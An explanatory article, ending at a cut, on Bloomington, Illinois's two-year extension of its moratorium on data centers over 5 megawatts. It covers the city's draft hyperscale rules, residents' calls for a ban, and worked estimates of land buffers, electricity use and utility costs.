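# Bloomington, Illinois, extends its data center moratorium by two years

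## Bloomington and its first six-month pause

In November 2026, the city council of Bloomington, in central Illinois, voted unanimously to add two years to its moratorium on proposals for data centers using more than 5 megawatts of power, according to *Bloomington extends data center moratorium by 2 years* (Seils, 2026), a report for the local public radio station, WGLT. The moratorium began in May as a six-month measure.

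### Data centers, megawatts and moratoriums

A data center is a building that houses computer servers, along with their power supply and cooling. Websites, search engines, cloud storage and artificial intelligence services depend on these buildings, which range from small office spaces to massive warehouses, according to FOX 9's *Minneapolis data center development pause approved by city council* (2026). The City of Bloomington's *Bloomington City Zoning Code* limits the term to buildings used primarily for computing, so a server room inside an ordinary office building does not count.

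A megawatt is 1,000 kilowatts. It measures power, the rate at which a building draws electricity, rather than the total energy it uses over time. Five megawatts would run 5,000 one-kilowatt space heaters at once. A data center drawing five megawatts for a full day would use 120 megawatt-hours of energy.

"Hyperscale" is a looser word. In the industry it usually means a data center that draws 100 megawatts or more, but Bloomington is planning rules for "hyperscale" centers of 5 or more megawatts, according to WGLT's *Bloomington mayor checks in with peers on data centers* (2026). In Springfield, Missouri, draft definitions class centers of 5 to 25 megawatts as "medium" and only those above 25 as "large." The council there has postponed a vote on them, according to KSMU's *Springfield City Council postpones vote on bill providing definitions for data centers* (2026).

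Most residents who came to meetings had in mind enormous campuses, the kind that Bloomington's code compares to a small town in the infrastructure they need. Data centers can need as much power as a small city, and the US Department of Energy has projected that they could use up to 12% of the country's electricity by 2028, according to Axios' *The City-County Council passed a data center moratorium. Here's what's next* (2026). The moratorium covers both these enormous campuses and buildings a small fraction of their size.

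A moratorium is a temporary legal pause during which a city refuses new applications of a certain kind, usually so that it can write rules for them. Businesses already open can keep operating, as they can under the moratorium in Mattoon, Illinois, described in the city's *City Council Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

### The city and its 2025 standards

Bloomington is the seat of McLean County and had about 79,000 residents at the 2020 census. It borders the Town of Normal, which has its own council, and people often call the two Bloomington-Normal. Ameren Illinois is the main electric utility. WGLT's *Bloomington residents speak out against data centers at public forum* (2026) reports that the city already has two small data centers, which City Manager Jeff Jurgens distinguished from the "AI farms" that residents were worried about.

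Bloomington's zoning code already covered data centers before 2026. On April 28, 2025, the council added a section on them, along with the definition quoted above. The section, available on eCode360, deals mostly with a data center's appearance from the street and its placement on the lot. A developer needs administrative approval of a site plan. A wall facing a public road must change in material, color or pattern about every 150 feet, or have windows, doors or similar features on at least 30% of its surface. Faux windows count. Cooling towers and other rooftop equipment may exceed the district's normal height limit, up to 65 feet. The section also calls for 1.5 parking spaces per employee and entrances where a 26-foot truck can turn around without backing onto the public road.

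Two of the provisions affect neighbors more directly. One requires a natural buffer strip along the edge of the property, at least 100 feet wide or 10% of the lot's width or depth, whichever is less. A lot 600 feet deep would need 60 feet at the front and rear, while a campus a mile across would need no more than 100 feet.

The other limits low-frequency noise to 50 decibels next to the lot line, 35 decibels at 25 feet from it and 30 decibels at 50 feet. These limits are strict compared with the 90 decibels of low-frequency noise that the same code allows an asphalt plant at the lot line. The sound of a large facility hardly fades over 50 feet, so a developer would in practice have to design for the 30-decibel limit, which is roughly the level of a whisper.

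A general provision in the same part of the code lets a developer who cannot meet one of these standards apply for a special use permit, which can waive the standard.

The section doesn't cap electricity or water use, and it applies the same standards to a modest building on a vacant city lot and a hyperscale campus, even though the definition the council adopted that day mentions both. Cities 92.9, a local radio station, described the 2025 standards as "baseline requirements", which seems fair because they would have governed how a large data center looked and sounded but left water and power, the main subjects of the 2026 meetings, to any applicable state and federal rules.

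### From airport land to the public forums

By early March 2026, data center proposals were already causing arguments elsewhere in central Illinois, in Logan County and the city of Pekin, and McLean County officials wanted zoning rules ready in case the county received one, according to WGLT's *McLean County Board to consider zoning changes* (2026).

Data centers came up at the Bloomington City Council on March 23 through an agenda item that did not mention them. The item was an agreement between the city, the Central Illinois Regional Airport and CES Farm, LLC. It would have let the city apply for a state planning grant on behalf of the owners of land near the airport, who would have paid the local share of the cost. City staff saw potential for an industrial park there, but residents suspected a data center. Ten of the 11 people who spoke that evening opposed a data center on 375 acres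 south of Ireland Grove Road and Abraham Road, according to WGLT's *Residents bring objections to the idea of a data center* (2026).

Their evidence was thin. No report from that night links a data center developer to the airport land. One speaker, Alan Leger, noted that the project's land use plan included a "technology park" and asked what kind of technology the city meant. Others said a data center would bring few permanent jobs, higher energy bills, and heavy water use to a city that had just been through a drought. Mayor Dan Brady had taken the item off the agenda at the start of the meeting and said it would come back at a later one.

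Within weeks, though, officials confirmed that developers were interested in the area. In early May, Jurgens said there was "real interest" from outside developers in building a hyperscale center. He had earlier told WGLT that the city probably had no room for one inside its limits and might seek to annex county land. The city later used milder wording. *Bloomington to consider temporary moratorium on data centers* (Stock, 2026) quoted officials acknowledging "potential interest" in a site adjacent to Bloomington. When asked publicly who was interested, Jurgens said he had no specific entities he could share.

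Brady and Jurgens held two public forums on the subject on May 6, at 2 p.m. and 6 p.m., in the Bloomington Center for the Performing Arts. Cities 92.9 and the television station WMBD give the date as May 2, which was a Saturday, but WGLT reported at the time that the afternoon session was on a Wednesday, which fits May 6. Cities 92.9 and WMBD quote the same statement from the city, so the error may have come from that statement.

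About 70 people came to the afternoon session, and some two dozen spoke. Only one, a retired IT professional named Bill Clark, was in favor. He argued that AI was inevitable, that someone overseas would use it if Americans did not, and that Bloomington should take the opportunity if it arose. He also wanted regulation, which he thought should come from the state.

Most of the others worried chiefly about water. Jurgens told the audience that the city uses 10 million gallons on an average day and 17 million at peak, and that it would keep looking for new sources with or without a data center. In February he had told WGLT that aging mains were losing up to 3 million gallons a day, which is as much as 30% of average use. Those losses help explain the question from Dale Nafziger, a former nursery owner, who asked why a city with water problems was discussing the idea at all.

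Farmland also came up repeatedly, since a site outside the city limits would probably take some. Wayne Karplus suggested using a brownfield (abandoned or underused land that may be contaminated) instead, and proposed the former rail yards on the west side. He also wanted to know who had approached the city. Craig Gates complained that nobody had tried to convince residents of the benefits of a data center, as someone would have to for a new hospital. He said the debate had gone straight to whether Bloomington should have a data center.

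Gates had a point about the order of events, since the forum came before any application. There were no figures for power, water, jobs or tax revenue to check. Residents were arguing about data centers in general, and the officials on stage could tell them little about the one that might be coming. Several people at the forum asked for a moratorium like the one nearby Champaign County had adopted the month before.

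### The council takes it up

The following week the city announced that its staff would propose a moratorium. The council discussed the idea on May 18 at its Committee of the Whole, a monthly meeting where members discuss issues but do not vote. Around 30 members of the public attended. Fourteen spoke, all against data centers and for a pause of at least six months, and another 15 had emailed comments against data centers, according to WGLT's *Bloomington City Council members signal support for 6-month data center moratorium* (2026).

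Every council member supported the pause, but not all of them wanted the same thing from it. Sheila Montney described driving past a 1,500-acre center that stretched for 2.8 miles, and drew applause when she said the city should never entertain anything of that type. Michael Mosley wanted to bring in experts and find out what kind of data center might suit Bloomington, what protections its infrastructure would need, and how to weigh economic development against demands for power and water. Michael Straza addressed residents' worries about water and said the city would need another source "no matter what." Cody Hendricks thought the discussion had come months late.

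A six-month pause suited all of these positions, which partly explains why it passed so easily. Members asked staff to draft an ordinance for the next regular meeting.

### The May 26 ordinance

The council unanimously approved the moratorium on May 26 with little debate. It was to last six months, and the city had to hold at least two public hearings in that time. Jurgens said the council could extend it, according to WGLT's *Bloomington approves 6-month moratorium on data centers* (2026). Council member Abby Scott said the purpose was to put regulations in place, as the city of Aurora and McLean County had done, and asked for that work to start immediately.

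Under the pause, the city would not allow applications for data centers above the threshold, McIntyre (2026) wrote in *Bloomington places six month moratorium on data center projects*. Developers with smaller projects could still apply under the 2025 standards. Normal's council had approved its own pause earlier in May, with no size threshold, and renewed it in September, as Fogerson (2026) reported in *Normal Town Council hears financial trends, approves data center moratorium extension*.

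Accounts of the Bloomington threshold differ slightly. According to WGLT's report of the vote, the moratorium applies to any facility "designed with a capacity of greater than 5 megawatts", and Seils likewise wrote "more than 5 megawatts" in November. McIntyre wrote "five or more", as did WGLT in June and July. The difference affects only a data center of exactly 5 megawatts, though a developer could well choose that figure on purpose. "Greater than 5" is more likely to be correct because it comes from the report of the vote and sounds like the wording of an ordinance, but only the ordinance's text could settle the question.

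The word "designed" may matter more. A company could put up a building with equipment for 20 megawatts and run it at 4 for the first year. The moratorium blocks that application if the test is design capacity, but if the test is actual power use, as most of the press reports put it, the company could argue that the moratorium doesn't apply.

Jurgens explained the choice of a size threshold in June. He said smaller centers were already in the community and did not use the same amount of resources, and that he had not heard as many people worry about them. He also gave a rough calendar, reported in WGLT's *City of Bloomington lays out general timeline for data center moratorium* (2026). Experts on subjects such as water and electricity would answer questions at a special meeting of the planning commission, probably in late August. The commission, an appointed body that holds hearings on land-use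 rules and advises the council, would then hold a first hearing on draft regulations around October 1 and a second around November 5. Six months from the vote ended on November 26, so even if every date held, the council would have about three weeks after the second hearing to agree on permanent rules.

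## The two-year extension and how its length was set

The planning commission held its two hearings later than Jurgens had intended, on October 16 and November 16. The second hearing came ten days before the first pause expired on November 26, Thanksgiving Day. The council normally meets on the second and fourth Mondays of the month, so it had one regular meeting left, on November 23, to pass permanent rules, extend the pause or let it lapse.

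The city's data center rules weren't ready. The city had published a first draft on October 9 and a second on November 10, and the second still left some points undecided, according to *Second draft of Bloomington data center rules include NDA ban* (Seils, 2026). Many of the residents who came to the hearings wanted the city to ban data centers rather than finish the rules.

### The hearings and the call for a ban

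According to *Crowd calls for stricter limits, ban on data centers* (Denison, 2026), at least 42 people commented at the first hearing, a special meeting on a Friday. That was three times as many as the council had heard in person on May 18. The speakers had a week to read the draft before the hearing.

Residents who ask for stricter limits accept that the city may approve a large data center on the right terms. But for residents who want a ban, even strict rules would be a step backward, because they would give developers a way to get a permit, which the moratorium currently prevents.

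Supporters of a ban brought their case to the council on November 9, six days after the election. One resident told members that the results gave them a mandate to ban data center development (Seils, 2026, *Bloomington council hears call for hyperscale data center ban*). This argument is weaker than it sounds for Bloomington's council, because Illinois cities elect their councils in April of odd-numbered years and no member had just won or lost a seat over data centers. Members could still learn something about public opinion from the results.

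The next day the city released its revised draft, which included a ban on nondisclosure agreements, tougher fines and specific limits on water use during a drought. These provisions partly addressed critics' concerns. The second hearing took place on Monday, November 16, at the Bloomington Center for the Performing Arts. The crowd was smaller than in October and generally opposed the draft, preferring an outright ban on hyperscale projects, according to Seils (2026), in *Bloomington's Planning Commission recommends extending data center moratorium by a year*.

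The smaller turnout may mean that opposition had weakened, or that people who spoke in October saw no need to return. Neither hearing measured opinion across the city, and residents who would accept a well-regulated data center had less reason to attend than those who wanted to stop one.

The scope of such a ban would depend on how the city defined "hyperscale." If it used its own 5-megawatt threshold, the ban would in effect make the moratorium permanent. If it used the industry's 100 megawatts, the ban would still allow a wide range of mid-sized data centers, which would need rules.

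City officials had been considering an outright ban on data centers for months. Jurgens said in July that they had received questions about whether the city could impose one and were looking into it, WGLT (2026) reported. That depends on state law as well as on what the council wants.

Some opponents hoped the state would act instead. Illinois People's Action, an advocacy group, wanted a complete ban, possibly through a statewide moratorium. State Rep. Sharon Chung, a Democrat who represents parts of Bloomington-Normal, said that had never been an option, according to NPR Illinois' *Rep. Sharon Chung seeks compromise on state data center regulations* (2026). Chung sees the problems data centers have caused elsewhere as lessons for writing better rules. She wants data centers to provide their own clean energy in some form and to plan how to keep rising electricity costs off residents' bills.

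Chung disagrees with the ban's supporters partly about whether rules can work. They cite damage in other places as a reason to keep data centers out, while she thinks Illinois can identify the mistakes that caused it and avoid them. Bloomington's draft rules are based on the same assumption.

### From six months to two years

On November 16, the planning commission considered extending the moratorium by six more months but recommended a year instead. The recommendation was not binding, and the council unanimously chose two years, Seils reported. Her story appeared at 6:51 a.m. on Tuesday, November 24, so the council almost certainly voted at its regular meeting the evening before.

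The proposed extension had therefore doubled twice in two weeks:

| Extension | Where it came from | Approximate end of the pause | Total length from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Question put to the planning commission | Late May 2027 | 12 months |
| 1 year | Planning commission's recommendation, November 16 | Late November 2027 | 18 months |
| 2 years | City council's vote, November 23 | Late November 2028 | 30 months |

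These dates assume that the extension begins when the first pause expires. If it began with the council's vote instead, it would end three days earlier, on November 23 rather than November 26, 2028.

The city holds an election on April 6, 2027, during the extension. Under the six-month option, the moratorium would have expired about seven weeks later, and a council with newly elected members would have had to deal with it almost immediately. The two-year extension removes that deadline, though candidates can still campaign on the moratorium and the next council can change it.

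### What the extension stops

The extension keeps the threshold at more than 5 megawatts, and smaller projects remain subject to the 2025 standards.

The moratorium applies only within the city. Land outside falls under McLean County's rules, and the county passed detailed zoning requirements for data centers in June, according to WGLT. The site that had attracted potential interest in the spring was next to Bloomington, so a developer there might apply to the county instead, unless the project needed annexation or city services. Although the city won't accept applications during the moratorium, companies can still buy land and plan projects.

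A city council can ordinarily repeal or amend its own ordinances, so members could vote to end the moratorium early, whether or not they had adopted permanent rules by then. They could also extend it again. If the council does nothing, the extension runs for the full two years.

### How long a pause needs to be

In April, Champaign County, about 50 miles to the southeast, also debated how long a data center moratorium should last. A county committee cut a proposed 12-month moratorium to nine months, but the full board restored the 12 months after dozens of residents asked for the longer pause, according to NPR Illinois' *Champaign County Board approves 1-year data center moratorium* (2026). The dispute was over only three months, but the arguments are useful for judging Bloomington's much longer extension.

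Board member Emily Rodriguez's main reason for restoring the year was that staff lacked the capacity to finish the work in nine months. Bloomington's experience supports her concern, since its staff produced two drafts during the first pause but ran out of time to settle everything in them. That is a good argument for some extension but a weaker one for two years, because a city that wrote and revised a full draft in six months would probably not need another 24 months to complete it.

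Andrew Rehn of the Prairie Rivers Network, an environmental group, gave a different reason for the longer pause. He said it would have no downside if the county finished early, because the moratorium would end once the board finalized its ordinance. Bloomington's council could do the same by repealing its moratorium when it adopts permanent rules. If the council kept to its own timetable, the extra time would then be only a safety margin.

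Unions in Champaign County doubted that extra time would help. Krissy Webber, business manager of Roofers Local 97, thought nine months was enough to bring in expertise and write clear policies, and warned that "more time doesn't mean better policy." Kevin Sage, who leads a regional council of building trades unions, also backed nine months. A longer pause could delay work for his members. He answered the complaint that data centers create mostly temporary jobs by pointing out that all construction jobs are temporary.

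Webber's warning applies more strongly to Bloomington, where the deadline is now two years away. Staff and council members could put off the hardest decisions, including whether to allow hyperscale centers at all. Members who had differed on that question in May, such as Montney and Mosley, could all support a longer pause, so the unanimous vote does not show that they now agree on it.

Pending state legislation is a stronger reason for a pause of more than six months. The POWER Act would set statewide rules on data centers' energy, water and environmental effects. Several Champaign County residents had hoped that a full year would give lawmakers time to act, but the bill failed in the spring session. In mid-November, Chung told NPR Illinois that she hadn't heard anything about the bill returning. She also wasn't sure it did enough.

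A pause ending in late May 2027 would have expired just as the legislature's next spring session was due to end, leaving the city little or no time to adjust its rules to a new law. A one-year extension would have given the city about six months to do so. The two-year extension covers the spring sessions of both 2027 and 2028, so the state would have a second chance to pass rules before the city's pause ended.

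Normal chose the shorter period, proposing in September to extend its moratorium by six months, through May 2027, according to *Normal proposes 6-month extension to data center moratorium* (Stock and Schlenker, 2026). The town was also waiting to see what state lawmakers would do before committing to regulations. Unless Normal extends its moratorium again, Bloomington's will last about 18 months longer, and developers might be able to apply in Normal while Bloomington remains closed to them.

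Legal risk was another consideration in Champaign County, where Urbana resident Amy Young feared that a shorter moratorium could lead to fights with developers. She called 12 months of due diligence "our legal insurance policy." Her point was that a county with carefully prepared rules would be easier to defend, though a longer pause helps only if officials use the time to prepare them.

### The mayor's case for using the time

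Brady made a similar point the day after the planning commission's vote. Seils (2026), in *Bloomington mayor says data center moratorium cannot be idle time*, reported that Brady wanted stakeholders to use the pause to draft an ordinance so the city would not be caught off guard. He also wanted to keep control of data center regulations local.

The danger he described is that if the moratorium expired before the council passed new rules, a developer could apply under the 2025 standards, which don't cap a data center's water or electricity use. The city would then be negotiating over a particular project without the rules it had spent years discussing. An ordinance setting new rules would also protect the city if a later council ended the moratorium early.

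Brady's emphasis on local control differs from Normal's decision to wait for the state, but it may be compatible with Chung's approach. Chung described state regulation as a framework municipalities could work from, and said communities in her district wanted one. Bloomington could write its own ordinance now and revise it to fit a later state law. The city would keep more control if that law set minimum standards that cities could exceed than if it replaced local rules.

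## What the draft rules would require

City staff had already drafted the ordinance that Brady wanted. In *Bloomington Proposes New Rules for Data Centers*, a report for Cities 92.9, Davis (2026) writes that they drew on months of public comment and on the rules that Aurora and McLean County had adopted. The October 9 draft goes well beyond the 2025 standards. It would limit water use and require a council vote on every large project.

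### Which data centers count as hyperscale

The strictest requirements apply to hyperscale data centers, which the draft defines as those that occupy at least 10 acres or need at least 10 megawatts. The 10-megawatt figure is double the moratorium's threshold.

Because the two thresholds differ, some projects would change category once the rules replaced the moratorium. A developer can't currently apply to build a 7-megawatt data center on five acres, but could under the draft, without having to meet the hyperscale requirements. A 4-megawatt center on 12 acres can go ahead today under the 2025 standards, but would count as hyperscale under the draft because of its acreage.

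The acreage test could also backfire. A developer planning a 6-megawatt building might buy nine acres instead of 15 to stay out of the hyperscale class, which would leave less open land between the building and its neighbors.

The power test depends on whether the city counts only the servers' power, which developers often quote, or also the power for cooling and other equipment. If a building's servers use 8 megawatts and everything else adds 30%, the building needs 10.4 megawatts. Davis's wording, "requiring at least 10 megawatts of power," suggests that the total counts, which would make this building hyperscale.

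### Where a hyperscale center could go

The draft would allow hyperscale centers only in the M-2 General Manufacturing District, and only with a special-use permit, which the council would decide on case by case. Under the 2025 standards, a developer needs only administrative approval of a site plan. Davis also writes that the council would have to consider each development, so administrative approval may no longer be enough for smaller data centers either.

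Buildings and major equipment would have to stand at least 1,000 feet from residential areas and "other sensitive locations." The widest buffer in the 2025 standards is 100 feet. Because the draft rule covers equipment, a developer presumably couldn't put generators or cooling units, often the loudest parts of a data center, within the 1,000-foot buffer.

A 1,000-foot separation takes up a lot of land. The table shows how much of a square site would be left for buildings and major equipment if homes stood along its edge.

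| Size of site | Length of each side | Usable land, homes along one side | Usable land, homes on all sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 acres | 660 feet | None | None |
| 40 acres | 1,320 feet | 10 acres | None |
| 160 acres | 2,640 feet | 99 acres | 9 acres |
| 375 acres | 4,042 feet | 282 acres | 96 acres |

The last row gives the size of the land near the airport that residents worried about in March. A site that size could hold a large campus even with homes all around it. A 10-acre site could hold a hyperscale center only if other land, such as factories or fields, separated it from the nearest homes.

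Jurgens said in the spring that the city probably had no room for a hyperscale center inside its limits. The draft would restrict the options further by allowing such centers only on M-2 land at least 1,000 feet from homes. For a very large campus, this might almost amount to a ban within the current city limits, depending on where the M-2 land lies. A developer would more likely look for farmland at the edge of the city, which the council would have to annex and zone as M-2 before granting a permit.

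The draft rules don't satisfy residents who want a ban. Davis correctly reports that the rules "would not automatically approve any data center project," but a city that lists something as a special use generally accepts that it can belong in that district under the right conditions. To refuse an application later, the council would need reasons tied to the particular project and site, and general opposition to data centers would be a weak reason.

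### Limits on noise, water and generators

The draft would limit noise and vibration and restrict water use and generator operation. Davis gives no figures for these limits.

The 2025 standards already limit low-frequency noise to 30 decibels at 50 feet from the lot line, which is very strict. If the new ordinance replaced that limit with a more typical one, it would allow more noise than the 2025 standards, even if it were tougher on almost everything else.

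Limits on generators also need detail. Data centers keep backup generators, often diesel, for power failures, and run them regularly to test them. A rule could confine those tests to weekday afternoons without affecting emergencies. It would also have to specify whether an operator may switch to its own generators when the grid is strained but has not failed, such as on a hot day.

For electricity, Davis mentions a study of how much a data center would need, but no cap on how much it may draw.

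### Studies and agreements

A developer would have to provide independent studies of environmental impacts, energy and water demand, and infrastructure needs. These would give the council the site-specific evidence it needs to refuse a permit or attach conditions. But even if a study found that a project would use 3 million gallons of water a day, the project could go ahead unless a limit or a council vote stopped it.

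"Independent" is also vague. A consultant from a separate firm could count as independent even if the developer hired them and they hope to be hired again. The city could avoid this problem by choosing the consultant itself and billing the developer.

The draft also calls for development agreements, which are contracts between a city and a developer that might settle who pays for a new water main or road. Hyperscale projects would need a community benefits agreement as well. Howell (2026), in *What a data center developer's community benefits agreement could mean*, describes these agreements as legal documents for investing in a community and enforcing specific promises to it. Some of Howell's sources see them as a way to build trust, and others call them empty promises.

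Both groups could be right, depending on the contract. A promise to pay the park district $200,000 a year is easy to enforce because it's clear whether the money was paid, while a promise to "support local education" is close to worthless. Timing also matters because the city has the most bargaining power before the council votes on the permit. If the developer could sign the agreement afterward, it would have much less reason to offer anything.

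### Reporting, monitoring and closure

The draft would require annual reports and compliance monitoring once a data center opened. Such reports are scarce in Illinois. The state keeps no master list of data centers, and no single agency oversees them, according to a University of Illinois report described in NPR Illinois' *Lessons from 3 communities* (2026). The report covered DeKalb, Aurora and Elk Grove Village, which together have half of the 34 data centers that have benefited from the state's incentive program. Among those centers, only Meta's in DeKalb reports its water and electricity use. Aurora is the only one of the three communities that requires such reports.

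The industry may not fight this part of the draft very hard. Brad Tietz of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told Capitol News Illinois that companies had a responsibility to do "a much better job of getting the facts out." He considers higher utility bills and water use the two biggest misconceptions about data centers. If he is right, published figures would help his members.

Annual reports and monitoring are useful only if somebody acts on them. Davis doesn't say whether city staff or an outside firm would do the monitoring. A developer's own annual report would be a weak check on data center noise, because the noise can change within hours and neighbors notice it at night.

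Developers would also need a plan for closing and decommissioning the site. Davis mentions no bond or other financial guarantee to back the plan. Without one, a company could go bankrupt and leave the city with nobody to pay for the work. Illinois already requires financial guarantees for taking down commercial wind and solar farms, so the idea wouldn't be new to landowners around Bloomington.

### The November 10 changes

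The revised draft would ban nondisclosure agreements for all projects, change the requirements for onsite energy storage, specify water restrictions during a drought, and toughen the fines, Seils reported. The draft still left some points undecided.

Onsite storage usually means batteries. At a data center, they can keep the servers running for the few minutes that generators need to start, and larger ones can reduce what the site draws from the grid when demand is high. Batteries also raise safety concerns, mainly about fire, so a city may want to require storage and also control where the batteries are placed.

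The drought provision addresses a weakness in any limit based on average use. A data center that cools by evaporating water could stay within an annual limit and still take too much in August, because it needs the most water in hot weather, when residents also use more and the reservoirs may be low.

The city would need current water-use figures to enforce this provision. A drought could begin and end between two annual reports, so the city would have to read the meters itself or ask for more frequent reports. The POWER Act, which a state Senate committee discussed the week before the council's vote, would require both monthly and annual water reports.

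### The ban on nondisclosure agreements

The October draft already banned nondisclosure agreements, so the words "for all projects" in November probably mean that the city extended the ban to data centers of every size. These agreements have become one of the most contentious issues in the national debate over data centers.

Developers have ordinary reasons for wanting nondisclosure agreements. Stacie McDonald, whose marketing firm helps developers communicate with residents, said they typically approach a town while still comparing sites. An agreement keeps competing towns from learning which properties the developer is considering and protects details of tenants, financing and engineering, according to Saxena (2026), *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?*. McDonald admitted that the secrecy often fails because workers at the site "tell the whole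 town."

Residents object that they may learn of a project only after officials have signed a deal, which may include tax breaks. Bloomington had a mild version of this problem in May, when Jurgens said he had no specific entities he could share. That doesn't mean he had signed a nondisclosure agreement. The ban on such agreements would prevent him from signing one, but it wouldn't by itself require him to name a company.

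Microsoft said in March that it would stop using nondisclosure agreements with local governments. Amazon made the same promise in October and OpenAI in November, though OpenAI kept narrow protections for confidential business information. Saxena points out that these pledges don't always cover partners or contractors. An OpenAI project in Wisconsin still relies on two confidentiality agreements that its partners signed with a state agency.

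Bloomington's ban could leave a similar gap. The city can stop its own officials from signing confidentiality agreements, but it would have a harder time restricting agreements between a developer and a landowner or state agency. Illinois public records law also lets governments withhold trade secrets, so some engineering and financial details could stay private anyway.

A ban in one city also gives developers a reason to talk to the next town first. The POWER Act would remove that incentive within Illinois by banning the agreements statewide. That gives Bloomington a good reason to want the state bill to pass, even if the city's own rules are stricter in other ways.

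### How a 50-megawatt application would fare

Suppose a company wants to build a 50-megawatt data center on a square 160-acre field just outside Bloomington, with houses along one side, and wants to join the city to get water service. If it applied now, the city would turn it away under the moratorium. Suppose instead that the council had ended the moratorium and adopted the draft rules with the November changes.

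The company couldn't ask city officials to sign a nondisclosure agreement at the first meeting. It could still keep its plans secret by agreeing privately with the farmer on an option to buy the land before it called the city.

At 50 megawatts, the project is five times the hyperscale threshold. The council would have to annex the field and zone it M-2, and could end the project by refusing either. With houses on one side, the company would have about 99 acres for its buildings and major equipment, which should be plenty. If there were houses on all four sides, it would have about nine acres, and fitting in the servers, cooling, generators and a substation would be difficult.

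If someone built a house 600 feet from the servers two years after the data center opened, the city would need to say whether the center was now in violation. Cities usually apply such distance requirements when they approve a project, but the ordinance should make this clear.

The company would then submit its studies, which might show that the site needed a new power line and 200,000 gallons of water a day. Davis described no limit on electricity use that would automatically disqualify the project. The water use might exceed the limit in the final ordinance. If it didn't, the council would have to decide whether the demand was acceptable and what the company should pay for.

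The application would be most likely to fail at the permit vote. Some members might agree with Montney, who said in May that the city should never entertain a 1,500-acre center, but a 160-acre project is a different case. Mosley wanted to know what kind of data center might suit the city, and the studies would at least give him some information to consider. The community benefits agreement could sway undecided members if the company had committed to it by then.

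If the company won approval and ran the center at full power, the center would use 1,200 megawatt-hours of electricity a day. In a drought, the effect of the new restrictions would depend on the center's cooling system. A closed-loop system with dry coolers, which release heat like a car's radiator, would need little water. If the center relied on evaporation, the company might have to reduce its computing, bring in water from elsewhere, or break the rule and pay the fine.

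The size of the fine would then matter. At an assumed price of 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, the center's electricity would cost $84,000 a day. A fine of $1,000 a day would add about 1% to that bill, and a company might treat it as a cost of doing business, while a fine of $50,000 a day would be harder to ignore. The power to shut off water or suspend the permit would probably work better than either fine, but Davis doesn't mention those options.

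### Where the draft stands

Jurgens defended the draft, saying it reflects residents' concerns and prioritizes transparency and the city's long-term interests. The November revisions were stricter in at least some respects, but they didn't satisfy supporters of a ban at the second hearing.

Industry supporters warned of the opposite outcome in the debate over the POWER Act, saying companies would build in other states if Illinois made its rules too strict, NPR Illinois reported. A developer could avoid a city ordinance even more easily, by choosing a site a few miles away. That would be a loss for Bloomington if it wants the tax revenue, but it would please residents who asked for a ban, at least if the new site didn't share their water supply.

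The draft is still a proposal, and no developer can apply under it. The 2025 standards still govern smaller projects, including a 4-megawatt center on 12 acres that the draft would treat as hyperscale. The council could change that at any time by adopting the draft rules without lifting the moratorium.

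## Electricity, water, noise and tax revenue

Bloomington and Normal held a joint panel discussion on the local effects of data centers on August 26, six weeks before the city published its draft rules. At least a couple hundred people attended the three-hour discussion at the Bloomington Center for the Performing Arts, according to WGLT's *Bloomington forum delves into details of data center impacts* (2026). The panelists included Brad Tietz, representing the Data Center Coalition; Andrew Rehn, climate policy director at the Prairie Rivers Network; Michael Brown, executive director of the Ecology Action Center, a local environmental organization; and Adam Zellner, president of the consulting firm Greener by Design.

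Most of the audience opposed data centers. People had submitted hundreds of questions in advance but couldn't ask any from the floor, so volunteers from Illinois People's Action handed out more than 100 red cards to hold up when they doubted a speaker. Several of the panel's claims involve numbers that can be checked.

### How much electricity 5 megawatts is

Rehn told the audience to think of a kilowatt as what one home uses, so a 1,000-megawatt data center would use as much electricity as a million homes. Consumer Reports uses the same ratio, comparing a typical 100-megawatt hyperscale center with 100,000 households.

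A building that draws 5 megawatts around the clock uses 43,800 megawatt-hours a year (5 megawatts × 8,760 hours). The US Energy Information Administration puts the average household's use at roughly 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year, so the building would use about as much electricity as 4,200 homes. Rehn's rule of one kilowatt per home gives 5,000 homes because it assumes each uses only 8,760 kilowatt-hours a year. Illinois homes use less than the national average, so his rule is a fair estimate locally.

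| Size of data center | Energy per year at full power | Equivalent US homes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 megawatts | 43,800 megawatt-hours | 4,200 |
| 50 megawatts | 438,000 megawatt-hours | 42,000 |
| 100 megawatts | 876,000 megawatt-hours | 83,000 |
| 1,800 megawatts (Joliet proposal) | 15.8 million megawatt-hours | 1.5 million |

Bloomington has about 34,000 households. A data center at the moratorium's threshold would therefore use about an eighth as much electricity as all the city's homes combined, and a 50-megawatt center would use more than all of them.

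Rehn said the Joliet proposal would use as much electricity as nearly 2 million homes and was "comparable to half of all of Chicago." The first figure is a little high based on the national average for a home, but close to what his own rule gives. The second makes sense only if it includes Chicago's offices, factories and trains, since the city has about 1.1 million households.

These figures all assume that a data center runs at full power all year, which few do. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) assumes that data centers use half their rated capacity on average. At that rate, the figure would fall to about 2,100 homes for the 5-megawatt building and 750,000 for Joliet. But the grid still needs enough power plants and lines to supply data centers at their highest draw, and those are a large part of what customers pay for.

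### Why bills can go up or down

An electric bill in Bloomington covers electricity, local wires, high-voltage transmission lines, and capacity, which is the assurance that enough power plants will be available on the hottest days. Ameren Illinois owns the local wires but buys power for its customers on a wholesale market. The Midcontinent Independent System Operator, or MISO, runs that market across 15 states and the Canadian province of Manitoba.

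A new data center can raise electricity costs in three ways. When demand goes up, MISO, the regional grid operator, has to use more expensive power plants, which raises the wholesale price for every buyer. If plants are scarce, the price of capacity also rises. And if the data center needs new lines, the utility may spread their cost among all its customers.

Fixed costs have the opposite effect. A utility has to pay for its existing lines and equipment however much electricity it sells, so a big new customer can take over part of that cost. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $600 million and sells 10 million megawatt-hours a year. A data center then buys another 1 million megawatt-hours a year, which is equivalent to drawing 114 megawatts nonstop.

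| Situation | Fixed costs per year | Fixed cost per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| No data center | $600 million | 6.00 cents |
| Data center uses existing equipment | $600 million | 5.45 cents |
| Data center needs $60 million a year in new equipment | $660 million | 6.00 cents |
| Data center needs $90 million a year in new equipment | $690 million | 6.27 cents |

At $60 million the two effects cancel out. Above that, other customers pay more, unless the data center's contract requires it to pay for the new equipment. *Impacts of Large Loads on Electricity Rates*, a primer from the Energy Systems Integration Group, says more generally that rates tend to fall when a new customer brings in more revenue than it costs to serve, and to rise when it brings in less.

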